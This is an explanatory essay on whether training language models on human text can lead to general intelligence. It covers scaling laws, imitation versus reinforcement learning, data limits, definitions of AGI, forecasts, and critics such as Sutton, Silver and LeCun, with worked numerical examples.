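# Can training on human text produce general intelligence? Scaling, imitation and self-improvement

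## The question, and how today's systems learn

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that can do the whole range of intellectual work people do, rather than one specialised job. The debate over how to build it centres on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which acquire most of their knowledge by predicting text that people wrote. Some researchers expect this training to lead to general intelligence as the models grow. Others argue that a system that copies human output will fall short, and that a machine has to learn from the results of its own actions. Many developers combine the two approaches, starting with human text and adding trial and error afterwards. Because the leading models of 2026 mix these methods, one model's success does not by itself show which method was responsible.

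### Networks, weights and prediction

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple units in layers. Each unit receives numbers, multiplies each one by a number called a weight, adds up the results and passes the total on, usually after a small adjustment such as turning negative totals into zero. The weights are set by training, not by hand. During training, the network produces an output and a formula measures the error. A procedure called gradient descent then works out whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the error, and moves it slightly in that direction. The largest of the six models in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a fully open release by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, has about 379 billion weights, and the larger model in DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has 1.6 trillion.

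A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Suppose each word in the sentence "Rain fell all night" is one token. After "Rain", a half-trained model might give "fell" a probability of 0.10. After "Rain fell" it might give "all" 0.05, and after "Rain fell all" it might give "night" 0.40. The standard penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next token. Here the penalties are 2.30, 3.00 and 0.92, which average about 2.07. Gradient descent adjusts the weights slightly to raise all three probabilities, and training moves on to the next passage. Researchers have found that the average penalty falls in a regular way as models and datasets grow, and they call a formula fitted to that fall a scaling law.

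Suppose the model had also assigned "day" a probability of 0.35 as the last word. "Rain fell all day" is just as good a sentence, and it may have been true, but the model gets no credit for it because training scores only the probability of the word the writer used. Next-token prediction is therefore a kind of imitation learning, which trains a system to reproduce what a demonstrator did in the same situation. Here, the demonstrator is the writer and the situation is the text so far.

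Developers usually freeze a model's weights when training ends. A user can still teach the model something for the length of a conversation, which is called in-context learning. For example, a good model will follow the rules of an invented card game if the user pastes them into the prompt. DeepSeek-V4 accepts a million tokens at a time, enough for several novels, but nothing in the prompt changes the weights, so the user has to paste the rules in again for the next conversation. People, by contrast, keep what they learn on the job and build on it over weeks and years, which researchers call continual learning.

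People also seem to be more sample-efficient, meaning that they need less experience to reach a given level of skill. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in Transformer, illustrates this with driving. Its writer logged 50 supervised hours to qualify for a licence in Florida. Waymo's driving model has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation, yet its cars may still drive in circles for no apparent reason. The comparison somewhat overstates the human advantage, since a teenager has had years of practice at seeing and moving before the first lesson, but the gap is very large.

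### Learning from reward, and from another model

Reinforcement learning (RL) is training by trial and error: the system acts, something scores the result, and actions that led to higher reward become more likely. Suppose a model writes eight solutions to an algebra problem and an automatic checker finds two of them right. The right solutions score 1 and the wrong ones score 0, so the average is 0.25. Group Relative Policy Optimization, the method DeepSeek-AI uses, compares each solution's score with the group's average. The two right solutions are 0.75 above average and the six wrong ones are 0.25 below, so training makes the steps in the right solutions more likely and the steps in the wrong ones less likely. The usual version also rescales these differences by the spread of the scores. If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem,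 so the model's ability when RL begins matters a good deal.

The checker in this example is a verifier, which is anything outside the learner that can determine whether an answer is right. Proof checkers, software test suites and the rules of a game are all verifiers. The tone of a letter has no such check, so developers instead reward outputs that people prefer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, distinguishes between RL with verifiable rewards, which relies on a verifier, and RL from human feedback, which relies on people's preferences.

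Distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another network, the teacher, or of a slower process such as search. The student can copy the teacher's finished text or match the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next word. With the probabilities, the student can learn that "day" was nearly as likely as "night" after "Rain fell all", which is information that no single human sentence contains. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have produced highly capable models by fine-tuning on as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger one. The report also notes that distillation needs an existing teacher and so cannot directly advance the state of the art.

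A system can learn without human examples when a game supplies the verifier. AlphaZero, a 2017 DeepMind program, learned chess through self-play, meaning games against itself, and went on to beat Stockfish, a leading chess program. Before each move it searched ahead, and the search usually found a better move than the network would have picked without searching. A step like this, which turns a system's current way of acting into a better one, is called a policy improvement. AlphaZero's network then trained on the results of the search, which is distillation with search as the teacher.

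### How developers make a leading model

Developers train a language model in stages, each starting from the weights the previous stage produced. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large corpus. The result is a base model, which can continue a document but has not yet been trained to be useful. The K2 Team pretrained its flagship model on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text. DeepSeek-AI used 33 trillion for its larger model. The K2 Team says pretraining supplies most of the model's knowledge and takes most of the computing power. The team then continued training the model with the same objective on about 1.9 trillion tokens chosen more carefully, including long documents, worked reasoning and records of software agents carrying out tasks.

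After that, developers usually train the model on examples, which they call supervised fine-tuning. The model is still learning by imitation, but from selected demonstrations of good answers instead of text in general. Developers then use RL on checkable tasks. DeepSeek-AI put a separate copy of its base model through both steps for each of several domains, such as mathematics, coding, agent work and instruction following, and then distilled these specialists into a single model. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on another language model, describes a similar sequence of fine-tuning on examples, RL for reasoning and agent tasks, a more general round of RL, and finally distillation.

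The K2 Team changed the sequence by doing RL before fine-tuning on demonstrations. Starting from the last checkpoint of the prediction stage, it used RL to train five specialist models, one each for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and instruction following combined with abstention. Each specialist acted in an environment such as a sandbox, a search engine or a simulated user, and a verifier scored the outcome. The team merged the specialists by combining their weights, which takes a few minutes, then fine-tuned the merged model to fix weaknesses found in testing. RL took 4.7 days and fine-tuning took 8.6.

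The stages of training overlap more than their names suggest. The K2 Team's pipelines generated roughly 10 trillion synthetic tokens for pretraining, so a good part of what the debate calls human text came from software. *GLM-5* describes improving fine-tuning examples with specialist models that RL had already trained, and with rejection sampling, which means generating several answers and keeping the good ones. A model that imitates such examples is copying the results of other models' trial and error. Outsiders can trace this only for developers that publish their methods, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the public knows little about how companies build most of the advanced models. The report does say that gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from the later stages of training and from extra computation at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came mostly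 from bigger pretraining runs.

### Three claims in one debate

People who argue about whether language models "can get there" may have any of three claims in mind.

- Text prediction alone is enough. The strongest believers in scaling defend this, and an invented "Believer" in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Will scaling work?*, written eight months after GPT-4 came out, puts it in its pure form: with a much larger internet, scaling up a simple network would have produced a human-level mind.
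- Text prediction followed by RL is enough. This is the working assumption behind the recipes above, and it is the claim of those who expect the present methods to reach general intelligence with more computing power and moderate improvements.
- Human data is unnecessary or even harmful, and a system should learn from its own experience. David Silver, who led RL research at DeepMind from 2013 to 2026, has raised over $1 billion for a company, Ineffable Intelligence, that aims at superintelligence without imitating human data at all.

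People can reject the claim that prediction alone is enough and still train on human text. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has said that scaling language models will not by itself reach human-level AI. He mainly proposes a different kind of model, which learns from sights and sounds how the world responds to actions. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks that an age of scaling ended around 2025 and that the field is back in an age of research. His view implies that something is missing, but leaves open whether the missing part would replace pretraining or be added to it.

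The claims also call for different evidence. If a model with both kinds of training turned out to be generally intelligent, that would show the combination can work, but not whether a larger model could have succeeded on text alone or whether a system could have succeeded with no human data. Showing that human data is unnecessary also doesn't show that it is harmful. AlphaZero reached superhuman chess without human games, but human text may still be the best available start for law or medicine. Only the claim that human data does harm conflicts with what most developers now do.

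### What counts as general intelligence

A workable definition of general intelligence is the ability to learn and carry out nearly any intellectual task a capable person can, including tasks nobody prepared the system for. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Shane Legg proposed the term AGI for a book in 2001, unaware that it had been used in 1997. The book's criteria already included learning to solve problems unknown to a system when it was created.

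Small changes in the definition of general intelligence reverse the answer to whether current systems have it. A bookkeeper who learns in her first week that one supplier's invoices need a second signature still applies the rule six months later. A language model with frozen weights can follow the rule while it is in the prompt but does not retain it, so it fails a definition that requires lasting learning. This hardly matters under the standard Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) use in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, which is breadth across domains and solid performance within them. As Johnson reports for the University of California, they do not require perfection, mastery of everything or a humanlike design, and they conclude that current language models already qualify.

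*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires a system to match a well-educated adult in ten abilities worth ten points each, one of which is storing new information in long-term memory. GPT-5 scored 57 out of 100, with zero for memory storage. GPT-5 is now an old model and its total is dated, but a system with zero for memory storage and full marks for everything else would still score only 90 and fail to qualify as AGI. The definition given at the start is closer to this stricter standard because it requires learning as well as performance.

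Other definitions leave learning out. OpenAI defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites press reports of an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that tied AGI to $100 billion in profits. In September 2026, after the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test.

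Even with a well-chosen test, evaluators must decide whether they are testing the model alone or the model with its software and tools. On ARC-AGI-3, which puts a system in unfamiliar environments without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software around the model and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its tools, though they concede that this resembles calling a person more intelligent for owning a calculator.

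### Why forecasts depend on the answer

Forecasts of general intelligence also depend on how it is defined. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists targets ranging from systems that can do most human professions as well as a typical person to large measurable effects on the economy. Two forecasters can therefore agree about the technology and still give dates that are years apart.

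The dispute over training methods goes deeper. If the present recipe is enough, a forecaster can estimate how much computing power general intelligence will take, extend the trend in computing power and read off a rough date. If the recipe lacks an idea, say a workable method of continual learning, the same trend still shows how large the models of 2030 are likely to be, but it does not show when somebody will have the idea. An honest forecast then has two parts:

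P(AGI by year t) = p × F(t) + (1 − p) × G(t)

Here p is the chance that today's methods are enough to produce general intelligence, F(t) is the chance that it arrives by year t if they are, and G(t) is the chance that it arrives by then if they are not. Trends in computing power are useful for estimating F but of little use for estimating G.

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts the Dwarkesh Podcast, gave a 70% chance that scaling, better algorithms and better hardware would lead to AGI by 2040. He gave a 30% chance that the sceptic was right, in which case he expected a much longer path and named no date. He made this forecast at the time of GPT-4, but the split is still the right way to set out the problem.

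Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has put the chance that AGI still needs one or two big ideas at roughly 50%, Transformer reports. He estimates that AGI will arrive in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, whereas in December 2025 he said five to ten years. In April 2026 he still listed continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning as unsolved. Holding both views means expecting researchers to find any missing ideas within two or three years. That may be reasonable, since more computing power allows more experiments and AI systems increasingly help to run them. But it is still a judgement about the pace of discovery, and Hassabis has acknowledged that some of his urgency is meant to make governments and the public take the subject more seriously.

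## The case for scaling prediction

People who think today's methods are enough can point out that language models have kept improving for years as developers made them larger. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, offered an explanation in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), written after OpenAI announced GPT-3. That model had 175 billion weights, 117 times as many as its predecessor GPT-2, and it learned only by predicting the next token. Yet it could pick up a new task, such as unscrambling anagrams, from a few examples in the prompt, which nobody had designed it to do. Branwen took this as support for the strong scaling hypothesis. Once researchers have a network design they can apply uniformly and enlarge at will, he argues, more sophisticated behaviour will emerge without further invention, because it is the easiest way to do well on a large and varied body of data.

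### From memorised answers to general methods

Branwen observes that early in training, a network reduces its error fastest by memorising facts and picking up surface patterns, and that a small or uniform dataset never requires more. A larger dataset can, as addition shows. There are 8,100 ways to pair two two-digit numbers, and Branwen thinks a network could probably store tens of thousands of sums in the space it would need to represent addition itself, so memorising takes less space. Three-digit numbers give 810,000 pairs, enough that the general method takes less space than memorising them. A network trained on text full of sums of all lengths should therefore learn the method, provided it is large enough to represent it and trains for long enough.

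Branwen applies the same reasoning to learning. Internet text contains so many tasks, each in slightly different versions, that no network can store a separate routine for every one. A routine for working out the current task from its context takes less space and predicts better. He suggests that GPT-2 was too small, or trained too briefly, to learn such a routine.

Some experiments outside language fit this account. Branwen reports that game-playing agents trained on hundreds of levels learned those levels individually and got worse at others, but that agents trained on thousands began to handle levels they had never seen. Those agents learned by reinforcement learning, so the result supports training on varied experience in general rather than on text in particular.

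Branwen also describes what a model gains at each stage of learning to predict text. He measures its error in bits per character, where one bit is the information in a coin toss. A model that guesses at random has an error of 8 bits. Learning letter frequencies lowers the error to about 5, spelling and punctuation to 3 or 4, and associations between words to just under 3. At about 2, sentences start to make sense. Somewhere between 1 and 2, samples read like human writing for a few sentences and then contradict themselves. Branwen puts human performance at about 0.7.

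The later gains are much smaller, even though they require more understanding. Branwen's example is the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that chooses between "he" and "she" at random incurs one bit of loss at that word, or about 0.014 bits per character averaged over the sentence. Forgetting that a character died ten sentences ago raises the average loss even less. Branwen argues that once only such errors remain, a model can improve only by getting better at causes, motives and logic.

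Before GPT-3, Branwen doubted that this argument would work in practice. Computer scientists know of several algorithms that can solve every problem in theory but would need a computer bigger than the universe. Similarly, a low enough prediction error might require intelligence, but the world might not have enough text or computing power to reach that error. GPT-3 persuaded him because its error was on the curve extrapolated from smaller models. He had worried that the curve would flatten early, and it hadn't, but how far along the curve a model would reach general intelligence was still a guess.

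### Prediction as compression

Ilya Sutskever gave the best-known illustration of this argument in a conversation with Jensen Huang the day after OpenAI released GPT-4 (transcribed in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, 2023). He describes a detective novel with a complicated plot. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone and is about to name the criminal. To predict the next word well, a reader must have understood the clues. Sutskever concludes that a network that predicts text better also understands it better.

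The example also shows how weak the incentive can be. Suppose there are six suspects. A model that doesn't use the plot gives each a probability of one in six, for a penalty of 1.79. A model that uses the clues might give the culprit 0.9, for a penalty of 0.11. The difference is large for that token, but averaged over a novel of, say, 130,000 tokens, it is only about 0.00001. Training rewards solving the mystery, but it rewards thousands of easier improvements far more.

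Sutskever connects prediction with compression. A coding program that uses a model's predictions can store a token in about log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability the model gave that token. The half-trained model in the first section's example would need about 9 bits for "fell all night", and raising its probability for "night" from 0.40 to 0.80 would save one bit. Lowering the average prediction error is therefore the same task as shrinking the stored text. Sutskever argues that the only way to compress text extremely well is to find the regularities in whatever produced it, including people's motives and the physical world.

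An early OpenAI experiment gave him some evidence. Researchers trained a small network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews and found a single unit that tracked whether a review was favourable, even though nobody had labelled the reviews. He also points out that networks trained only on text can identify red as closer to orange than to blue. He says visual facts get into writing slowly, but there is a lot of writing. These cases suggest that prediction can teach a network about the world that text describes, but they don't show how complete that knowledge becomes.

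The invented Skeptic in the Dwarkesh Podcast essay accepts that intelligence involves compressing experience but denies that the compressed result is itself intelligent. On this view, Einstein was clever because he could come up with relativity, and a student does not become cleverer than Plato by learning it. In a language model, gradient descent does the compressing during training, and the trained network is the result. The objection is somewhat weaker if the network can also find patterns in new material in its prompt, as GPT-3 began to do, but it still applies to learning that has to last beyond one conversation.

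### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that language models are not limited to the abilities of the people they imitate, because predicting text can be harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. The writer could choose 89 and 97 and multiply them to get 8,633. A model that reads from left to right is given 8,633 first and has to factor it to predict what follows. With larger primes, the line is still easy to write but extremely hard to predict.

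Ordinary text can also be harder to predict than to write. The results section of a scientific paper records what happened in an experiment, so predicting it requires predicting how the experiment turned out. An author may spend days on a passage that the model has to predict one token at a time, with limited computation for each. Even mistakes are harder to predict than to make. Anyone can misremember a date, but an observer would have to know a person very well to predict which wrong date they would give.

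Yudkowsky concludes that predicting text is harder than being a human. Commenters on the essay objected that being a human has no fixed level of difficulty either, since a cleverer person does it better. One reviewer wrote that Yudkowsky had retreated in the comments to a narrower claim, that human ability is not enough to predict text perfectly. This narrower claim is sound, and it refutes the idea that text prediction leaves no room for improvement beyond the human level. It does not settle whether training can find those improvements.

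Sutskever made a more ambitious claim to Patel in March 2023. He said that if a network models people well enough, a user could ask it what someone with far greater insight would do, and it might extrapolate correctly even though no such person exists. When Patel asked where that insight would come from, Sutskever answered that the network could deduce it from data about ordinary people, to a decent degree but not indefinitely.

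### What next-token training can guarantee

In *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, Cao and Vempala (2025) prove that training a network to predict the next token can teach it structure that spans many tokens. They consider a test that takes the beginning of a document and the next k tokens and outputs yes or no, for instance to whether the passage contains a mismatched bracket or an invalid step. If 3% of real continuations and 13% of the model's fail the test, it has an advantage of 0.10 in telling them apart.

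The proof uses any such test to improve the model by lowering the probability of continuations that fail it. Cao and Vempala show that this reduces the average next-token penalty by at least the square of the advantage, divided by 4k. With an advantage of 0.10 and k = 10, the reduction is at least 0.00025. A slightly larger network could build the test into its own predictions. If enlarging the network no longer reduces the penalty by that much, no test within the permitted size has that advantage. The developer does not need to know the tests, and has at least a 90% chance of succeeding after trying two model sizes. The required network size grows polynomially with k and the size of the test, and does not depend on the length of the document.

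The result depends on strong assumptions. It covers recurrent neural networks, which process one token at a time and keep a working memory, whereas most current language models are transformers, which can draw directly on all the earlier text. It assumes that training finds the lowest possible penalty for each network size, which gradient descent may not do. The tests must also be recurrent networks of limited size and running time.

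The proof's upper bound on the model's running time grows exponentially with k. In the factoring example, a small test can check two factors by multiplying them, so the theorem guarantees a compact model that passes, but the bound allows that model an impractical amount of time. Cao and Vempala point out that language models fail to complete such factorizations once the numbers are large enough. The guarantee also concerns matching the training text, including its mistakes. It explains how next-token training can produce long, coherent passages, but it doesn't show that the model will become more capable than the people who wrote the training text.

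### The scaling law

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind measured how prediction error falls in practice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the average penalty per token, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the penalty that would remain for an unlimited model with unlimited data, because writers often have several reasonable words to choose from. The second term is the penalty added by having a finite model, and the third is the penalty added by having finite data. The constants A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, a = 0.34, B = 410.7 and b = 0.28.

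Their model Chinchilla, which gave the law its usual name, had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens:

- cost of finite size: 406.4 / (70 billion)^0.34 ≈ 0.083
- cost of finite data: 410.7 / (1.4 trillion)^0.28 ≈ 0.163
- total: 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

A penalty of 1.94 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% for the token the writer used. With unlimited model size and data, that probability would be about 18%. Doubling the model's size would reduce the penalty by about 0.018, and doubling the data would reduce it by about 0.029. Earlier practice had favoured very large models trained on comparatively little text, but Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both together.

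In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research institute, recovered the data points from a graph in the paper and found that the published constants fitted them poorly. Their own fit was E = 1.82, A = 482, a = 0.348, B = 2,085 and b = 0.366. For Chinchilla it gives a total of 1.97, almost the same as before, but the part due to finite data falls from 0.163 to 0.075. The part of the error that more scaling could remove falls from about 0.25 to about 0.16. Two formulas can therefore give similar predictions for existing models but considerably different estimates of how much improvement is left.

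Both versions of the formula also limit how much a larger model can improve sample efficiency. If the model were infinitely large, the second term would vanish, and the model could reach Chinchilla's penalty with about 320 billion tokens under the original constants or about 190 billion under the refitted ones. That is between four and eight times less text than Chinchilla used. Sutskever estimates that a person hears roughly a billion words in a lifetime. The formula may not hold for networks so much larger than those in the experiments, but it gives no reason to expect that larger models will learn from as little text as people do.

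In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), Branwen still considers scaling broadly correct, but he lists sample inefficiency among several anomalies that it does not explain. He proposes training extremely large networks on small, carefully chosen datasets, with unusually large adjustments to the weights. He hopes these networks will generalise more like people, but rates the proposal "unlikely".

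### From lower error to new abilities

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who wrote the newsletter AI Snake Oil, argued in 2024 that there was "virtually no chance" that scaling alone would lead to AGI. They argued that scaling laws describe only how well models predict the next word, while users care about what models can do. New abilities had appeared as models grew, but no law showed that this would continue.

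Steady improvement in prediction can produce sudden gains in ability. Suppose a task takes twenty steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task 12% of the time. At 95% accuracy per step, it succeeds 36% of the time, and at 99%, 82%. This supports the case for scaling, because a small gain in accuracy can turn a useless system into a useful one. It also makes forecasting harder, because a forecaster needs to know how much of the average improvement in prediction will occur on the steps the task depends on.

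The Dwarkesh Podcast essay's Believer replies that performance has been predictable. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's performance from models that used as little as a ten-thousandth of its computation. The Skeptic answers that many of the benchmarks on which scores rise with scale mainly test recall, citing a question about who was president when Bill Clinton was born. That objection is weaker now that systems do well on unfamiliar tasks, such as the environments of ARC-AGI-3. But those systems were also trained with RL, so their results don't show what prediction alone can do.

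Branwen's *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* notes that even GPT-2 seems to predict text better than people do on average, yet falls far short of them on most real tasks. This is a more awkward problem for the original argument. In 2020 Branwen had imagined that a model with human-level prediction would understand everything, but his condition was that it do as well as a person on every string, which is much stricter than doing as well on average. A model can get ahead on average by knowing more names, formats and turns of phrase, and still do worse than a person on words that depend on reasoning. Branwen suspects that people predict the important tokens better, and asks how they do it.

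The choice of training text also affects which abilities a model gains. A network trained on a random sample of the web uses much of its capacity to predict gossip, advertisements and forum posts, and getting better at these may do little for its mathematics. Developers get more of the abilities they want by including more worked problems and good code. Some of the apparent gains from scale therefore come from better data selection.

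Scaling also works only when several conditions hold at once. The training objective must keep rewarding better models and leave no shortcuts for scoring well without improving. The data must contain patterns at many levels of difficulty, common enough to learn but not so simple that the network soon learns them all. The network must be able to represent those patterns and remain numerically stable as it grows, and the training procedure and hardware must cope with its size. A fault that is barely noticeable in a small model can ruin a large one. These requirements help explain why researchers took so long to discover scaling. They also make the hypothesis harder to test, because its defenders can reasonably blame the engineering when a larger model disappoints.

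### How much text is left

Under the scaling law, larger models need more data, and the supply of human text is limited. Sutskever told Patel in 2023 that the data situation was still good but that text would eventually run out. Huang, speaking with Sutskever that month, mentioned an estimate of 4 to 20 trillion useful tokens in the world but did not endorse it. DeepSeek-AI has since trained on 33 trillion tokens, so the estimate was too low unless machine-written or repeated text made up the difference.

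In 2024, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI made a much larger estimate of the stock of public human text, about 300 trillion tokens after adjusting for quality and repetition. They expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. Going from DeepSeek-AI's 33 trillion training tokens to 300 trillion, about nine times as many, would lower the penalty by about 0.03 under the original Chinchilla constants and by about 0.013 under the refitted ones. That is a small gain from using nearly all the public text there is, though it could matter if Branwen is right that the last gains in prediction are the most valuable.

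Developers have several ways to stretch the supply of training text. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that a model can train on the same text up to four times and learn almost as much as it would from fresh text. YouTube holds about 150 billion minutes of video, but Narayanan and Kapoor calculated that its usable speech would come to much less than the 15 trillion tokens Meta had used for its Llama 3 model. They expected more from careful filtering, which can let developers train equally capable models on much smaller datasets.

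Defenders of scaling put more hope in text that models write themselves. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Patel in 2023 that developers could generate data in many ways and that he did not expect a shortage to stop progress. Narayanan and Kapoor replied the following year that developers were using synthetic text to fill specific gaps, not to increase the total. That is no longer true of every developer, since the K2 Team used trillions of synthetic tokens in pretraining. Such text may not teach a model as much as new human writing would. Rewriting an encyclopedia article adds variety but no facts, though a model that solves a problem and checks the answer can add a correct solution that nobody had written down.

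The Believer hopes to solve the data shortage with checked answers of this kind. Once a model can complete a long proof one time in a hundred, RL can reinforce that success, and the model can work up to longer proofs. The Skeptic objected in 2023 that nobody had shown RL adding to a model's underlying abilities rather than bringing out what it had already learned. Whether or not RL adds abilities, a developer who solves the data shortage this way is no longer relying on predicting human text.

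### What defenders of scaling now mean

Few of scaling's prominent defenders now claim that text alone is enough for general intelligence. Even in 2020, Branwen called GPT-3 a big part of the picture but not all of it. He wondered whether researchers would soon be discussing models a hundred times larger, trained on text, video and robotics data, as the backbone of an RL agent working on thousands of tasks. In October 2025 he added a note to *The Scaling Hypothesis* answering "Roughly, yes". Sutskever told Patel in 2023 that the existing approach would go very far but would probably not be quite the form that AGI took.

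Amodei still uses the word "scaling" but now applies it to RL as well as text prediction. In an interview with Patel in February 2026, he said he still held the view, which he had written down in 2017, that clever techniques matter much less than computing power, the amount and quality of data, the length of training and an objective that keeps working as everything grows. He counts both text prediction and RL as such objectives. He also expects RL to follow the same course as pretraining, where models generalised poorly until they were trained on text from across the internet instead of narrow collections.

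## The case against imitation

Critics of imitation think that predicting text leaves out something that more text and larger models won't supply, but they disagree about what is missing and how to add it. Richard Sutton and David Silver favor reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error from their own experience. Yann LeCun's *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), slides from a Harvard lecture, advises researchers to abandon reinforcement learning too, except when planning doesn't produce the expected result.

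### Predicting people and predicting the world

Sutton helped found reinforcement learning and won the 2024 Turing Award. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he says that mimicking people who have a model of the world, as language models do, is different from having one. A model of the world, in his sense, predicts the results of an action, whereas a language model predicts what a person would say.

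For example, someone who reads years of weather diaries will learn that rain tends to follow a falling barometer needle. The diaries don't show whether pushing the needle down would bring rain, because no diarist tried it, but anyone with a barometer can find out in a day.

The best reply to Sutton builds on Yudkowsky's point that a model has to predict the results sections of scientific papers. Repair forums and software logs are also full of actions and their results. A model can learn from a physics textbook that barometers don't cause rain. This knowledge is second-hand, but so is much of what people know. Sutton's point holds best for consequences nobody has recorded.

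Sutton also argues that a text predictor has no goal. He follows the computer scientist John McCarthy in defining intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. When Patel suggests that predicting the next token is a goal, Sutton replies that it doesn't count, because the predictions don't affect the tokens that arrive. Without a goal, he says, there is no right thing to say, and so no ground truth for checking what the model has learned. He therefore rejects Patel's view that pretraining gives a model useful knowledge that trial and error can build on.

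Pretraining does have a standard of correctness, since the model's prediction is compared with the actual next token and the weights change when the prediction is poor. Sutton replies that this token shows the model what to say, not how the world will respond. Once training ends, nothing that happens changes the model. Patel points out that a model will forecast a user's reply if asked, and that a model working on a mathematics problem may notice that an approach is failing and start again. Sutton accepts that the model will give a forecast, but says that a wrong one leads to no adjustment, by which he means no lasting learning. His claim is wrong if changing course within a conversation counts as adjustment. If only changes to the weights count, his objection is to frozen weights rather than to training on text.

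Patel also says the models that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad seemed to have the goal of solving the problems. Sutton makes an exception for mathematics, where a system can have the goal of finding a proof. But he compares this to planning, which works out the consequences of given assumptions, whereas the consequences of acting in the physical world have to be learned. Programming doesn't fit this division so well, because an agent that runs its code and reads the error message has acted and observed the result.

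The two also disagree about how children learn. Sutton denies that infants learn by imitation, because nobody gives them examples of which muscles to move. Patel cites the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's account of seal hunting in the Arctic, which has too many steps for any individual to work out, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton agrees with the account but calls such copying a small addition to trial and error, and says that anyone who understood a squirrel would almost understand human intelligence. That is hard to accept if general intelligence means the intellectual work people do, since squirrels do none of it. But squirrels do keep learning throughout their lives, which language models don't.

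### Do predictors contain world models?

Researchers have tested whether training on sequences alone can produce a model of whatever generated them. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network on lists of moves from Othello, a board game in which players flip each other's discs. According to Transformer, the network was never shown the board or the rules. After training on 20 million randomly generated games, it chose an illegal next move only about 0.01% of the time. It did nearly as well on games that began with an opening move the researchers had left out of its training data, so it wasn't just recalling games.

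Li and colleagues then trained a second network, called a probe, to work out from the first network's internal activity whether each square was empty, black or white. The probe was wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with 26.2% when the first network had random weights. When the researchers altered that activity to represent a different position, the predicted moves changed to suit that position. The first network had built a representation of the board and was using it to predict moves.

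In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues got a less favourable result when they trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. Nearly every turn the models produced was legal, but when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the models' routes, it contained streets that don't exist, some of them running over others. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, accuracy fell from almost 100% to about 67%. Models trained on random routes handled detours better than models trained on efficient ones, probably because efficient routes contain few examples of what to do after a wrong turn.

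Vafa and another group of colleagues followed this up in 2025 with a study of simulated planetary orbits. Their transformer learned to predict the orbits accurately without learning the law that produced them. When they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its answers didn't follow Newton's law of gravity, and the formulas that best described those answers differed from one sample to another.

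All these networks were small and trained for one purpose, so the results are weak evidence about how good a leading system's world model is in 2026. The Othello result still refutes the claim that learning to continue sequences can never produce a model of the world. The other two results show that a network can predict very accurately with a bad world model, and that the faults may appear only when somebody changes the situation.

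### The flat-Earth model

In *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, a WIRED interview from April 2026, Silver gives a thought experiment in which a language model is released in a world where people believe the Earth is flat. He says that if the model couldn't interact with the real world, it would remain a flat-earther even if it kept improving its own code. Vatican Observatory's *Galileo Condemned by AI* similarly argues that a model trained on the writing of Galileo's time would have been far more likely to endorse Tycho Brahe's astrology than Galileo's argument that the Earth goes round the Sun.

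Next-token training favours the most common claim in the text even when it is false. Suppose that 98 of every 100 relevant sentences call the Earth flat and two call it round. A model that gives "flat" a probability of 0.98 and "round" 0.02 has an average penalty of about 0.10 on that word. A model that gives the correct word, "round", a probability of 0.90 and "flat" 0.10 has an average penalty of about 2.26, so training would push it towards "flat".

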